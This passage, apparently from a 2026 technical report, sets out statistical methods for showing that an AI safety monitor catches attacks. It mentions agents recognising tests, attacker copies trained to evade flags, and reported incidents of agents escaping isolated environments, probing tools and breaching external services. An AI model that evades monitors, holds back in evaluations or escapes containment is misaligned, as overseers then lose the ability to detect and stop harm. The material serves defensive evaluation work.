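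Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. METR (2026) observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. METR added that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to evade detection. The same concern applies to a model that is a surprisingly clumsy attacker.

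The matching harmless tasks help to separate these explanations. If an agent completes 80% of authorised changes to safeguards but only 30% of attacks that require the same steps, a lack of technical skill is unlikely to explain the gap. The agent is probably refusing or holding back, although it may also find concealment difficult.

The company can then train a copy of the agent to attack, rewarding runs that cause the specified harm without being flagged. This should remove most refusals, but it may not bring out an ability that the model never shows during training, because there is nothing to reward. The copy is dangerous, so the company should keep it isolated and delete it afterwards. People can help by planning the attacks and correcting mistakes in execution before the scoring phase. A strong model from another developer provides a further check, because it is less likely to share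 whatever makes the first model hold back. The company should report the monitor's lowest recall against any of these attackers.

### Testing the whole installation

One report in Sharma and colleagues' programme initially seemed to show a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful answers, but a flaw in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through after the flag. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the flaw.

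The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that a review METR and Redwood Research published in October 2026 found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, and that OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards. A red team therefore has to attack the whole installation, including the logging, the settings that switch monitoring on and the route to a reviewer. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* gives an estimate that the monitoring system could have covered only about 75% to 94% of traffic from OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model. At 75% coverage, a monitor with 90% recall would flag at most 67.5% of attacks spread evenly across that traffic.

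Outside reviewers can look for such gaps without having built the system, but the value of their report depends on what they may publish. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The reviewers had no right to disclose those redactions independently. An earlier pilot was more open about redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

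Internal checks often can't replace outside review. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve safety policies they examined a score of zero for involving internal auditors. The invented company should let its outside reviewers publish the pass criterion, the number of attempts and the lowest recall, and say whether the company removed anything that affected their conclusions. METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes. The invented company's reviewers should return to test its monitoring system again after any repairs.

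## How many test cases a detection claim needs

Before the red team scores the monitor, the invented company has to decide how many attacks to stage with each strategy. Its clause requires at least 89% recall with 95% confidence.

### Tests without a miss

Suppose the monitor's true recall is R and the company stages n attacks whose outcomes are independent. The monitor catches all of them with probability Rⁿ. A monitor that only just falls short must pass at most 5% of the time, so Rⁿ can be no more than 0.05, which gives

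n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(R).

For 90% recall, this is 2.996 / 0.105, or 28.4, so the company needs 29 attacks and the monitor has to catch all of them. The same formula gave the 2,995 harmless runs needed to certify a threshold.

To allow up to c misses, the company needs the smallest n for which

Σ C(n, j) (1 − R)ʲ Rⁿ⁻ʲ ≤ 0.05, summed from j = 0 to c.

| Recall to show | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
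|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 89% | 26 | 42 | 56 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.66% | 880 | about 1,390 | about 1,850 |

The last row shows the recall the company would need to intercept 90% of attacks. This recall rounds to 99.7%, but the rounding affects the number of attacks needed to show it, which would be 998 for a recall of exactly 99.7%.

According to ASTM's *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution*, an aerospace inspector may have to show, with 95% confidence, a 90% chance of finding cracks of a critical size. The inspector can do so by finding 29 out of 29 such cracks, which is the first test in the 90% row.

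Each additional nine in the required recall makes the test about ten times as long. Showing 99.99% recall, the lower end of SIL 4, would take 29,956 attacks without a miss. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the same numbers for tests of how often a model produces harmful output. The largest of the eight test suites in that paper has 2,100 prompts, enough to show that harm occurs less than 1% of the time but too few to show that it occurs less than 0.1% of the time.

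### Why a longer test can be fairer

Allowing one miss adds 17 attacks to a test for 90% recall and 174 to a test for 99%. But a company that insists on a perfect score will reject many good monitors. A monitor with 97% recall exceeds a 90% requirement, but it catches 29 out of 29 attacks only 41% of the time. It passes 60% of the time with 46 attacks and one miss allowed, 72% with 61 attacks and two misses allowed, and 91% with 103 attacks and five misses allowed. A monitor with exactly 90% recall has about the same chance of passing each of these four tests.

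The company's own trial uses 200 attacks for each strategy and allows 14 misses. A monitor with 95% recall passes about 92% of the time. One with 90% recall meets the 89% requirement but passes only 9% of the time. For that monitor to pass nine times out of ten, the company would have to stage about 8,000 attacks, so improving the monitor would probably be better.

### The interval around a measured recall

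After a test with misses, the company needs the lowest true recall that is still compatible with the result. The usual exact method is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. If the monitor catches k of n attacks, the lower bound L is the solution of

Σ C(n, j) Lʲ (1 − L)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summed from j = k to n.

A monitor with a recall of exactly L would do at least this well 5% of the time, and a worse monitor would do so less often. If the monitor catches all n cases, the equation simplifies to Lⁿ = 0.05.

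Suppose the monitor catches 95 of 100 attacks. The best single estimate of its recall is 95%, but L is 89.8%, so the test hasn't demonstrated even 90%. To demonstrate 95% with 100 attacks, the monitor would have to catch at least 99. A larger test narrows the gap between the estimate and L but doesn't close it. If the monitor catches 950 of 1,000 attacks, the test demonstrates 93.7%.

Many researchers instead quote a two-sided 95% interval, which puts 2.5% in each tail. For 95 detections in 100 test cases, that interval runs from 88.7% to 98.4%. A minimum requirement concerns only the lower end, so the one-sided bound is the right one, and the company should say which it uses.

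The textbook confidence interval for recall is the measured recall plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. After 29 catches out of 29, this interval shrinks to the single value 100%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that how often the interval contains the true value varies erratically, and that textbook advice about when it is safe to use is unreliable. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that such intervals also fail on small tests of language models and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), the Wilson interval and the Bayesian Jeffreys interval performed best on simulated yes-or-no data.

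Those intervals are narrower than the exact Clopper-Pearson intervals, which *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes as often wider than necessary, but Clopper-Pearson's error rate never exceeds the stated 5%. If a monitor catches 95 of 100 test cases, Wilson's lower bound is 90.1%, so the monitor passes a 90% requirement that it would fail under Clopper-Pearson. Under the Wilson rule, a monitor with exactly 90% recall would pass this test 5.8% of the time. That is only slightly above 5%, but a company that has promised 95% confidence should use Clopper-Pearson and write that choice into the pass criterion before it sees the results.

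### Variants of a few attacks

All these formulas assume independent outcomes. A red team can easily write ten versions of one attack with different file names and cover stories, but a monitor that misses the first version will probably miss several others. The same problem arises in metal inspection. AFGROW's *Sample Size Requirements*, part of a handbook on damage-tolerant aircraft, states that the sample size is the number of different cracks, not the number of inspections. An inspector who misses one of 29 cracks can't examine the same 29 again and claim a sample of 58. Likewise, if the company runs its monitor five times on one transcript, it has still tested only one attack.

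The standard correction is the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of attacks in each family of variants and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two attacks from the same family. If ρ is 0, the variants are independent. If ρ is 1, the monitor catches either all of a family or none of it. Dividing the number of attacks by the design effect gives the effective number of cases.

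Suppose the company stages 300 attacks in 30 families of ten, with ρ at 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, which leaves about 55 effective cases. Adding more variants to each family would hardly help, since even 100 per family, or 3,000 attacks in total, would give only about 59 effective cases. Spreading the original 300 attacks over 100 families would give 150 effective cases.

The correction is only approximate. Kaur warns against putting the effective number into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which needs a whole number of independent trials, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which recall varies from family to family. If the monitor catches all 300 attacks, the lower bound depends heavily on the assumption:

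| Assumption | Lower bound on recall |
|---|---:|
| All 300 outcomes are independent | 99.0% |
| Beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.5 | 96.6% |
| The monitor catches all of a family or none of it | 90.5% |

The formula for a test without misses would give 94.7% for 55 cases, about two points lower than the result from the model that uses the same ρ. The company can't estimate ρ from a perfect score because the outcomes don't vary, so it has to take ρ from an earlier trial or use the last row.

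A detection claim also has to define what counts as one trial. If a tester sends a hundred probes and adapts each one to the last result, Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial, and counts a second only when another tester starts afresh. Developers don't always report the unit clearly. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal for four of 328 prompts, but Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. As Kaur points out, readers can't tell from this what share of responses were harmful, which is the rate that users experience.

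### The worst family and the pooled rate

Now suppose the monitor catches every attack in 27 of the 30 families, but only seven, five and three of the ten attacks in the other three families. Its pooled recall is 285 of 300, or 95%. If the company treats the outcomes as independent, the lower bound is 92.4%. But the misses are all in three families, so ρ is about 0.5, which more than doubles the margin of error and lowers the bound to roughly 90%.

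Even the corrected figure is an average, and recall is around 30% against a model that always uses the worst family. That estimate is rough, since three catches in ten are compatible with any recall from 9% to 61%, but even 61% would be far below the requirement.

Gaps like this occur in practice. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, examined a language-model system that extracts facts about patients' circumstances from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories.

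The company's clause concerns the strategy the monitor catches least often, so each family needs its own test. Testing 30 families with 26 attacks each and no misses allowed would take only 780 attacks, but a monitor with 99% recall in every family would almost never pass all 30 tests. With 93 attacks per family and five misses allowed, the same monitor would pass all 30 about 99% of the time, but the tests would take 2,790 attacks. Testing many families doesn't require a stricter confidence level, because the monitor must pass every test. If its recall is below 89% in even one family, it will fail that family's test at least 95% of the time.

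Few companies will build 93 realistic attacks for every family. They can avoid most of that work by testing only the strategies the red team nominates. The pooled rate is still useful for comparing two versions of a monitor on the same attacks.

### Choices made after seeing the results

The interval also assumes that the company fixed its threshold, its monitor and the length of the test in advance.

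If engineers see the monitor's scores for the staged attacks before they choose a threshold, they can pick one that happens to suit those attacks. Suppose they consider three thresholds, at which the monitor misses none, one or two of the attacks. Each threshold gives a lower bound on the detection rate that is too high 5% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the three is too high is about 9%, and it rises with every further threshold they consider. Engineers can avoid this problem by choosing the threshold without using the attacks that test the monitor, as the invented company does when it sets the threshold from harmless runs.

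Choosing among monitors causes a bigger error. If 20 monitors all have exactly 90% recall and each is tested on a separate set of 29 attacks, there is a 62% chance that at least one passes by catching all 29. The company can prevent this by using development attacks to choose one monitor and testing only that monitor on a separate final set. If all 20 have to take the final test, the company can divide the permitted 5% error among them, which means each has to catch 57 attacks without a miss instead of 29. Small revisions of a failed monitor count towards the 20, so the company has to keep a record of every version it tests.

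A team can also go wrong by testing until the result looks good. Under the aerospace rule that ASTM describes, an inspector who misses one crack out of 29 may examine 17 more and pass with 45 out of 46. In a test of fixed length, either 29 out of 29 or 45 out of 46 would show a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. But the second chance lets an inspector who finds exactly 90% of cracks pass 7.2% of the time, the same flaw as in the extended test for perimeter alarms. Starting with 33 cracks instead of 29, and still allowing 17 more after a single miss, keeps that inspector's chance of passing just under 5%.

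More frequent checks make wrong conclusions much more likely. In *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction*, Foo and Chang (2026) simulated 40 kinds of patient whose risk lay exactly on the boundary between two decisions. An ordinary 95% interval wrongly excluded that boundary for at least one kind of patient in 18.9% of simulations with a single look at the data and in 76.2% with 20 looks. Wider intervals that allowed for every planned look kept this error rate at about 0.5% or less.

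### Testing one attack at a time

When each realistic attack takes days to build, the company has good reason to stop as soon as it knows enough. A sequential test lets it check after every attack without exceeding the 5% error. One version works like a bet against the claim that the monitor's recall is 90% or less:

1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. After each catch, multiply the stake by 0.97 / 0.90, or about 1.078. The 0.97 is the recall the company hopes the monitor has.
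3. After each miss, multiply the stake by 0.03 / 0.10, or 0.3.
4. If the stake reaches 20, stop and conclude that recall is above 90%.

If recall is exactly 90%, the stake stays the same on average, because 0.9 × 1.078 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 to at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks it.

| Misses | Attacks in a test of fixed length | Attacks in the sequential test |
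|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 29 | 40 |
| 1 | 46 | 58 |
| 2 | 61 | 75 |

The sequential test needs more attacks for any given number of misses, but the company doesn't have to guess that number in advance. A monitor with 99% recall passes after about 49 attacks on average, and one with 97% after about 83. The company should still set a maximum, because a monitor with 90% recall or less may never pass. If the monitor hasn't passed by then, the company has not shown that recall is above 90%.

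*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) checked a test of this type on 8,000 simulated agents, each with 500 tasks and reliability exactly at the limit. With the worst of six betting rules, only 4.71% of the agents passed at any point. *CELEUS* (2026) uses the same mathematics to stop an evaluation once the interval is narrow enough.

To show good recall against a strategy, the company has to draw attacks from that strategy at random. A red team that chooses each attack based on earlier results can't measure average recall, because it looks for hard cases, but it can still show that the monitor fails. Zhou and colleagues let the tester bet against the claim that every sufficiently common kind of case meets the target. For the company's 89% requirement, each miss could multiply the stake by 0.40 / 0.11 and each catch by 0.60 / 0.89. Against a strategy that the monitor catches half the time,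 a starting stake of 1 would reach 20 after fewer than ten attacks on average.

In simulations, a tester who already knew where the weakness was could prove it existed with 15 to 25 cases. Testers who followed a fixed plan often passed a system that had a weakness. Their statistics were correct for that particular audit, but a pass was only weak evidence that a cleverer search would also find nothing.

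### Very small miss rates

To intercept 90% of attacks, the company's monitor can miss only about one attack in 294. With 200 staged attacks, this permitted miss rate is below one in the sample size. In *Extreme Binary Classification*, Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026) study classifiers whose permitted miss rate is below one in N, where N is the number of positive cases available. They explain that methods without assumptions about the scores can't give a useful guarantee in this situation. The obvious threshold, the lowest score of any known attack, catches every attack in the sample but is too optimistic about future attacks.

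The method estimates how far the scores might extend beyond the sample. One version takes roughly the √N lowest scores from N attacks, or 14 from 200, and calculates their average distance β from the next score up. It then sets the threshold below the lowest score by a margin of −β ln(1 − Q), where Q is a chosen confidence level. If β is 0.4 on a log-odds scale and Q is 95%, the margin is 1.2. Under the logistic model with unit spread, lowering the threshold by that much would more than triple the number of false alarms.

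The company can record every attack's score. A perfect result is much less reassuring if the lowest-scoring attack is barely above the threshold than if all the attacks are far above it. Recording signal strength also lets aerospace engineers test fewer cracks. AFGROW recommends at least 30 cracks when inspectors record signal strength, compared with 60 when they record only hits and misses.

The guarantee is harder to transfer because it relies on the extreme scores following a particular mathematical form, and Gruffaz and colleagues concede that their assumptions are difficult and sometimes impossible to verify. They also warn that the method can perform poorly if the cases form several distinct groups. For example, a new attack that looks like routine maintenance might score as low as the harmless runs, far below the range predicted from the tail of the known attacks' scores.

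Foo and Chang show why large datasets can mislead when the important event is rare. They tested rules for deciding when a model of infant mortality had enough data to identify high-risk births. A rule applied to the whole population stopped after about 141,000 births because the model could easily classify the low-risk majority. At that point, 56.8% of the births that might have needed follow-up were still unresolved. A stricter rule applied only to those births had still not stopped after 300,000 births and 1,660 deaths, although the model's general accuracy looked stable throughout.

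For a monitor, this means ten million harmless runs add nothing to a recall estimate, and hundreds of blatant attacks add little to a claim about subtle ones. Foo and Chang also point out that synthetic records generated from existing ones contain no new information. Paraphrased attacks are somewhat better, because the monitor's response to each is a new observation, but they don't add a new attack family. Foo and Chang's guarantee depends on the risk model being right. When they left out one term that mattered, every simulation that stopped had certified at least one wrong decision.

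### Attacks outside the sample

A confidence interval accounts for chance in which attacks the company drew from the strategies it tested, but not for strategies that nobody thought of, so the red team's lowest recall is still only an upper bound on the monitor's worst-case recall. Kaur argues more generally that the harmful cases could all lie in a region that the test almost never samples but that comes up constantly in real use, so a test that finds no harmful cases puts no limit on their real rate unless something links the test cases to real use.

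Even a monitor that catches 880 out of 880 attacks could miss every attack that uses a strategy the testers didn't consider. The company should publish the list of tested strategies with the bound, and use any further budget to look for new strategies before testing more attacks that use the old ones.

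## Evidence from operation: logs, replays, seeded tests and long use

Once the monitor is running, the invented company also collects logs, reviewers' verdicts and incident records. Functional safety has strict rules about when engineers may argue that a system is good because nothing has gone wrong in operation, an argument called "proven in use". After a year without recorded incidents, the company will be tempted to make an informal version of this argument for its monitor.

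### What functional safety asks of a long record

IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 both allow engineers to build a safety system with a component that wasn't developed to the relevant standard, if it has a good enough record from years of use elsewhere. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls the requirements very demanding. Among other things, the user needs a formal system for collecting reliability data that separates dangerous failures from safe ones, a record of hours in use, a history of firmware changes, and evidence that the new application is clearly comparable to the old one. Omron adds that engineers may rely only on the functions and interfaces that meet these conditions.

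Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* explains how long the record must be. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate and a device has had none in t hours, engineers can claim with confidence C that the rate is below λ once

t ≥ −ln(1 − C) / λ.

For SIL 2 and a device in constant use, IEC 61508 sets λ at one dangerous failure per ten million hours. Demonstrating this rate at 95% confidence requires about 30 million failure-free hours, which 10,000 devices would accumulate in about four months. ISO 26262 accepts 70% confidence, which reduces the requirement to 12 million hours. A single failure raises the 95% figure to 47 million hours, and some engineers would rather fix the fault and restart the count.

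For a device that seldom has to act, engineers count demands, the occasions when it must act, instead of hours of operation. IEC 61508 assumes one demand a year and rounds a year up to 10,000 hours, so 30 million hours count as 3,000 demands. A monitor's record likewise needs to count attacks, because harmless runs provide no evidence of recall. At 73 attacks a year, the invented company would take 41 years to face 3,000.

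A long record without failures is weak evidence of very high reliability. In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that if engineers start with no opinion about a system's failure rate, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is only about a half. The same holds when counting demands instead of hours, so under the same assumption a monitor that has caught 26 attacks in a row has about a 51% chance of catching all of the next 26.

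Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that testing cannot establish the reliability expected of life-critical flight software. Showing a rate below one failure per billion hours with 95% confidence would require running a single copy for about 340,000 years. Combining several separately written programs doesn't avoid the problem, because engineers couldn't feasibly test whether the programs' failures are independent.

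The company needs only 89% recall, so the contents of its record are a bigger problem than the length. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, call the standard's guidance on these statistics sparse and sometimes misleading. As Analog Devices points out, a software fault may appear only with particular inputs and then appear every time. Hours spent on other inputs don't test for it. Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”*, describes a temperature sensor that must keep working in unusually extreme conditions when something else in the system goes wrong. Years of ordinary use are poor evidence that it will, just as years of reading harmless runs are poor evidence that a monitor will detect a harmful one.

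A record may not even transfer between two uses of the same model. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure during the kind of cybersecurity tests involved in the incident. OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. A clean record in ChatGPT would therefore have been a poor guide to the model's behavior in those tests.

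### A year without a detected attack

Suppose the company's reviewers confirm no attacks for a whole year. The agents may not have attacked, or they may have attacked without anyone noticing. If attacks arrive at random at an average of N a year, and reviewers uphold every correct flag, the chance of a silent year is e^(−NR), where R is the monitor's recall. This is below 5% only if N × R is above about 3. How much the silence rules out therefore depends on recall:

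| Recall | Highest average number of attacks a year that fits a silent year |
|---:|---:|
| 90% | 3.3 |
| 39% | 7.7 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 0% | No limit |

If staged attacks have already established 90% recall, the silent year suggests that attacks are rarer than one in 22 million runs. But the company can't use the silent year to establish recall.

The same caution applies to OpenAI's July 2026 report that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since restoring limited access to a long-running model.

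### Verification bias and random audits

If a company's reviewers read only flagged runs, they learn how many flags were false alarms, but they don't find the attacks the monitor missed, so it seems to have missed none. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when doctors biopsy only patients whose scans look suspicious, and so don't find the cancers that the scans missed. In the fifty-day example, the reviewers would find nine of the ten attacks. If the monitor had flagged only four, they would find four, and its record would look just as perfect.

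To correct this, reviewers also have to read a random sample of unflagged runs. If they confirm A cases among the flagged runs and find M among a randomly chosen share s of the unflagged ones, then

estimated recall = A / (A + M/s).

Reviewing a random sample of unmarked runs works well for estimating a monitor's recall on frequent, minor misbehaviour. Suppose some agents claim to have run tests that they skipped, and a second monitor, which only writes to a log, correctly marks 3,000 such runs a day. Reviewers read 1,000 random unmarked runs and find five more cases, or 0.5%. At that rate, the 197,000 unmarked runs a day include about 985 misses, so the monitor's recall is about 75%. The estimate is rough, since five cases in 1,000 are consistent with a recall anywhere from 57% to 90%, but the work takes five reviewers only one week.

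The same method fails for rare attacks. At one attack per million runs and 90% recall, the company's monitor misses one attack every 50 days. Reviewers who read 5% of unflagged runs would come across a missed attack about once every 1,000 days. That sample would be nearly 10,000 runs a day, which would take 250 full-time reviewers at 12 minutes per run.

Recall would also remain uncertain if the reviewers found no attacks. After fifty days they would have read about 500,000 unflagged runs, but the attack rate among unflagged runs could still be as high as six in a million at 95% confidence. That rate would allow for 60 missed attacks alongside the nine caught, so recall could be as low as 13%.

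The company could concentrate its reviews on the runs where missed attacks are more likely. If it spread 20 reviews a day over all unflagged runs, it would find a missed attack about every 1,400 years. If half of the missed attacks are in the 1% of unflagged runs that the monitor scored as most suspicious, spending all 20 reviews there would shorten the wait to about 27 years. The company would then learn nothing about attacks that the monitor scored as less suspicious than that.

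A model can read the sample instead, which saves reviewers much of their time. OpenAI did this with a random 5% of the traffic that its first screening stage didn't flag. But missed attacks would be just as rare in the sample, and the second model might fail to recognise them.

Companies also learn what their monitors missed when an incident comes to light another way. A conventional security alert about unusual credential activity led OpenAI to discover its agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI then searched its records with improved monitors and found that, during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents had increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected network settings and probed the limits of their tools. A search like this can turn one incident into many examples, but mostly of behaviour the company now knows to look for.

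### Replays of known incidents

A replay tests whether the current monitor would catch a past incident. The company can give the monitor the recorded runs, or rebuild the environment and let the model act again.

OpenAI took the second approach before it restored access to its long-running model, in a test it reported in July 2026. It rebuilt a small set of internal environments in which the model had misbehaved, and ran the model there with the new safeguards. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than the old ones had, and OpenAI judged every miss to be of low severity. But the model didn't necessarily repeat its original actions, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction, so the two sets of safeguards may have faced different misbehaviour. OpenAI also published no counts.

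The severity ratings are also debatable. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out. The invented company would record this as a failed attempt, but it should still find out why the monitor missed it, because the next such command may work.

OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident to its expanded monitoring system. In the version of the replay it published in October, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes OpenAI's view that responders would have had time to interrupt the agents well before they could reach external services.

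That is a large improvement on July, when the monitors were not running on those evaluations. But as Diario TI notes, this is OpenAI's own reconstruction, and nobody has published an independent validation. NDTV Profit adds that a retrospective simulation doesn't establish that the system would catch every similar incident in time. Even if misses in different incidents are independent, one catch in one trial shows only that recall is at least 5% at 95% confidence. The incident involved hundreds of agents, but they shared messages and methods, so they don't count as hundreds of trials.

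Hindsight may have helped too. During its August investigation, OpenAI deliberately improved its monitor's recall on the types of behaviour seen in the incident. If the October system included those improvements, the incident had become development data, and the replay mainly shows that the fix works on the case that prompted it. The company can still use the replay as a regression test, to check that later changes don't bring the fault back.

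A replay that measures when an alert goes out also doesn't show how people would respond to it. One of OpenAI's internal teams had noticed agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access in late May. But the leaders who handled the resulting outage in July didn't know about the message board or realize how much the agents were communicating. A 30-minute alert would have helped only if somebody had understood it and acted.

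In September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training found a way onto the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Business Today notes that the team could therefore investigate while the run was still going. According to The Tribune, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed it on 1 October.

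This is better evidence than a replay because the incident was new to the monitors and the whole chain, including a person, worked in real time. The 18 minutes would meet the 30-minute limit in the invented company's clause. But it is one case, and OpenAI could describe it only because someone noticed it. A breach that nobody detected wouldn't appear in any replay or report, so these successes can't show what share of incidents the monitors catch.

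### Seeded tests

Airports also see too few real attacks to measure detection, so they make their own test cases. Software inserts fake threat images into the X-rays of ordinary bags, then reveals that the threat was fake after the screener has responded. In covert tests, undercover inspectors carry harmless imitation weapons or explosives through a checkpoint. The inserted images measure how well screeners read X-rays, while covert tests can also reveal failures in body searches and in the response to an alarm.

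A company can insert prepared transcripts into its monitor's input, which tests the monitor and the reviewers. It can also have an agent carry out a harmless imitation of an attack in the live systems, such as switching off a dummy safeguard. This tests the whole installation, including whether the run reaches the monitor, whether the logs are complete and whether anyone responds in time. Either way, the company knows how many tests it placed, so it can count the misses.

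Suppose the invented company places five seeded tests a day. If the monitor stops working and misses all five, the company has strong evidence of a fault within a day, since a monitor with 90% recall would miss all five only once in 100,000 days, if the tests are independent. A smaller decline takes longer to notice. To have a 90% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 90% to 80%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the company needs about 110 tests, or 22 days. To check the results every day, it should use a sequential test.

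The monitor would flag 4.5 of the five daily tests on average. Reviewing those flags would take 54 minutes and leave room for about 195 others. To stay within its audit budget, the company would have to raise the threshold slightly, which would lower recall only from 90% to 89.8% under the logistic model. With 50 tests a day, only 155 reviews would remain for other flags, and recall would fall to about 87.5%.

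Seeded tests may also keep reviewers alert. People tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is very rare. Without the tests, these reviewers see an attack in only about one of every 1,100 flags. Five tests a day would raise that to about one in 43, counting both real and imitation attacks.

But about 96% of those attacks would be imitations, so a reviewer might dismiss a real one as another test. The company should therefore have reviewers respond to every flag as if it were real, and tell them which flags were tests only after they record a decision. A small separate team can hold the list of tests and stop the response to a test before it disrupts anyone's work. Agents must not be able to read or change that list.

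The monitor may also recognise the imitations, for example if every dummy safeguard has a name that no real one would have. The company can look for such clues with the same simple classifier it used on the staged attacks, and it should keep changing the tests. As with staged attacks, even a perfect record wouldn't show that the monitor is honest.

Tests in live systems must also be harmless, which limits what they can imitate. The company can switch off a dummy safeguard, but it can't safely place subtly corrupted results in a research project that colleagues will rely on. Seeded tests will therefore tend to cover the attacks that are easiest to imitate safely. Their result is an average over those attacks, so it can't replace the red team's search for the worst permitted strategy.

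### Changes that call for renewed validation

For components with a long record, IEC 61508 requires engineers to analyse the impact of any difference between the old and new operating environments. Analog Devices suggests that for hardware these might include a different temperature range or power supply. For a monitor, the main changes are these:

| Change | How to detect it | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
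| New monitored model | Compare the model version logged with each run against the one in the requirement | Attacks by the new model, and the threshold on its harmless runs |
| New monitor, instructions or settings | Log every version, and rescore a fixed set of old transcripts each day | The choice of threshold, the staged attacks and the search for blind spots |
| New tools or tasks | Compare the tools, permissions and types of work in the logs with the approved list | Attacks that use them, and the threshold on the new harmless runs |
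| Shifted score distribution | Track the number of flags and compare the whole distribution with the one used to set the threshold | The threshold, then recall at the new threshold |

A new monitored model matters most because it may disguise its actions better or reveal less in its reasoning. The Stack reports that the UK's AI Security Institute confirmed the decline in monitorability that OpenAI had found in GPT-6 Astra. *Astra is hard to monitor* gives OpenAI's view that similar declines in later models would soon leave the company much less confident in its current monitoring. OpenAI has released data and code for many of its monitorability tests, so other companies can run them on each new model. A lower score is a good reason to delay deployment until the company has retested its monitor, though an unchanged score doesn't justify skipping the new attacks.

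When the company changes the monitor, it can reuse recorded attacks, but it also needs to search again for weaknesses, because the red team looked for blind spots in the old monitor. Even if the new model is equally capable, the monitor could lose recall until the company rewrites its instructions. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on two related models, Terra and Luna, partly because OpenAI had tuned the instructions for Sol.

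Scores can also shift without a planned change. The invented company expects about 200 flags a day, with a standard deviation of about 14 if harmless runs are independent, so 250 flags in a day would be hard to explain by chance. A fall in flags is more dangerous because it looks like an improvement. If every score falls by one unit on the log-odds scale, flags drop to about 74 a day, and under the logistic model recall drops from 90% to 77%. Rescoring the fixed set of old transcripts helps to find the cause. If their scores have fallen too, the monitor or its settings have changed. Otherwise, the company should look for a change in the agents' work or in the logs that reach the monitor.
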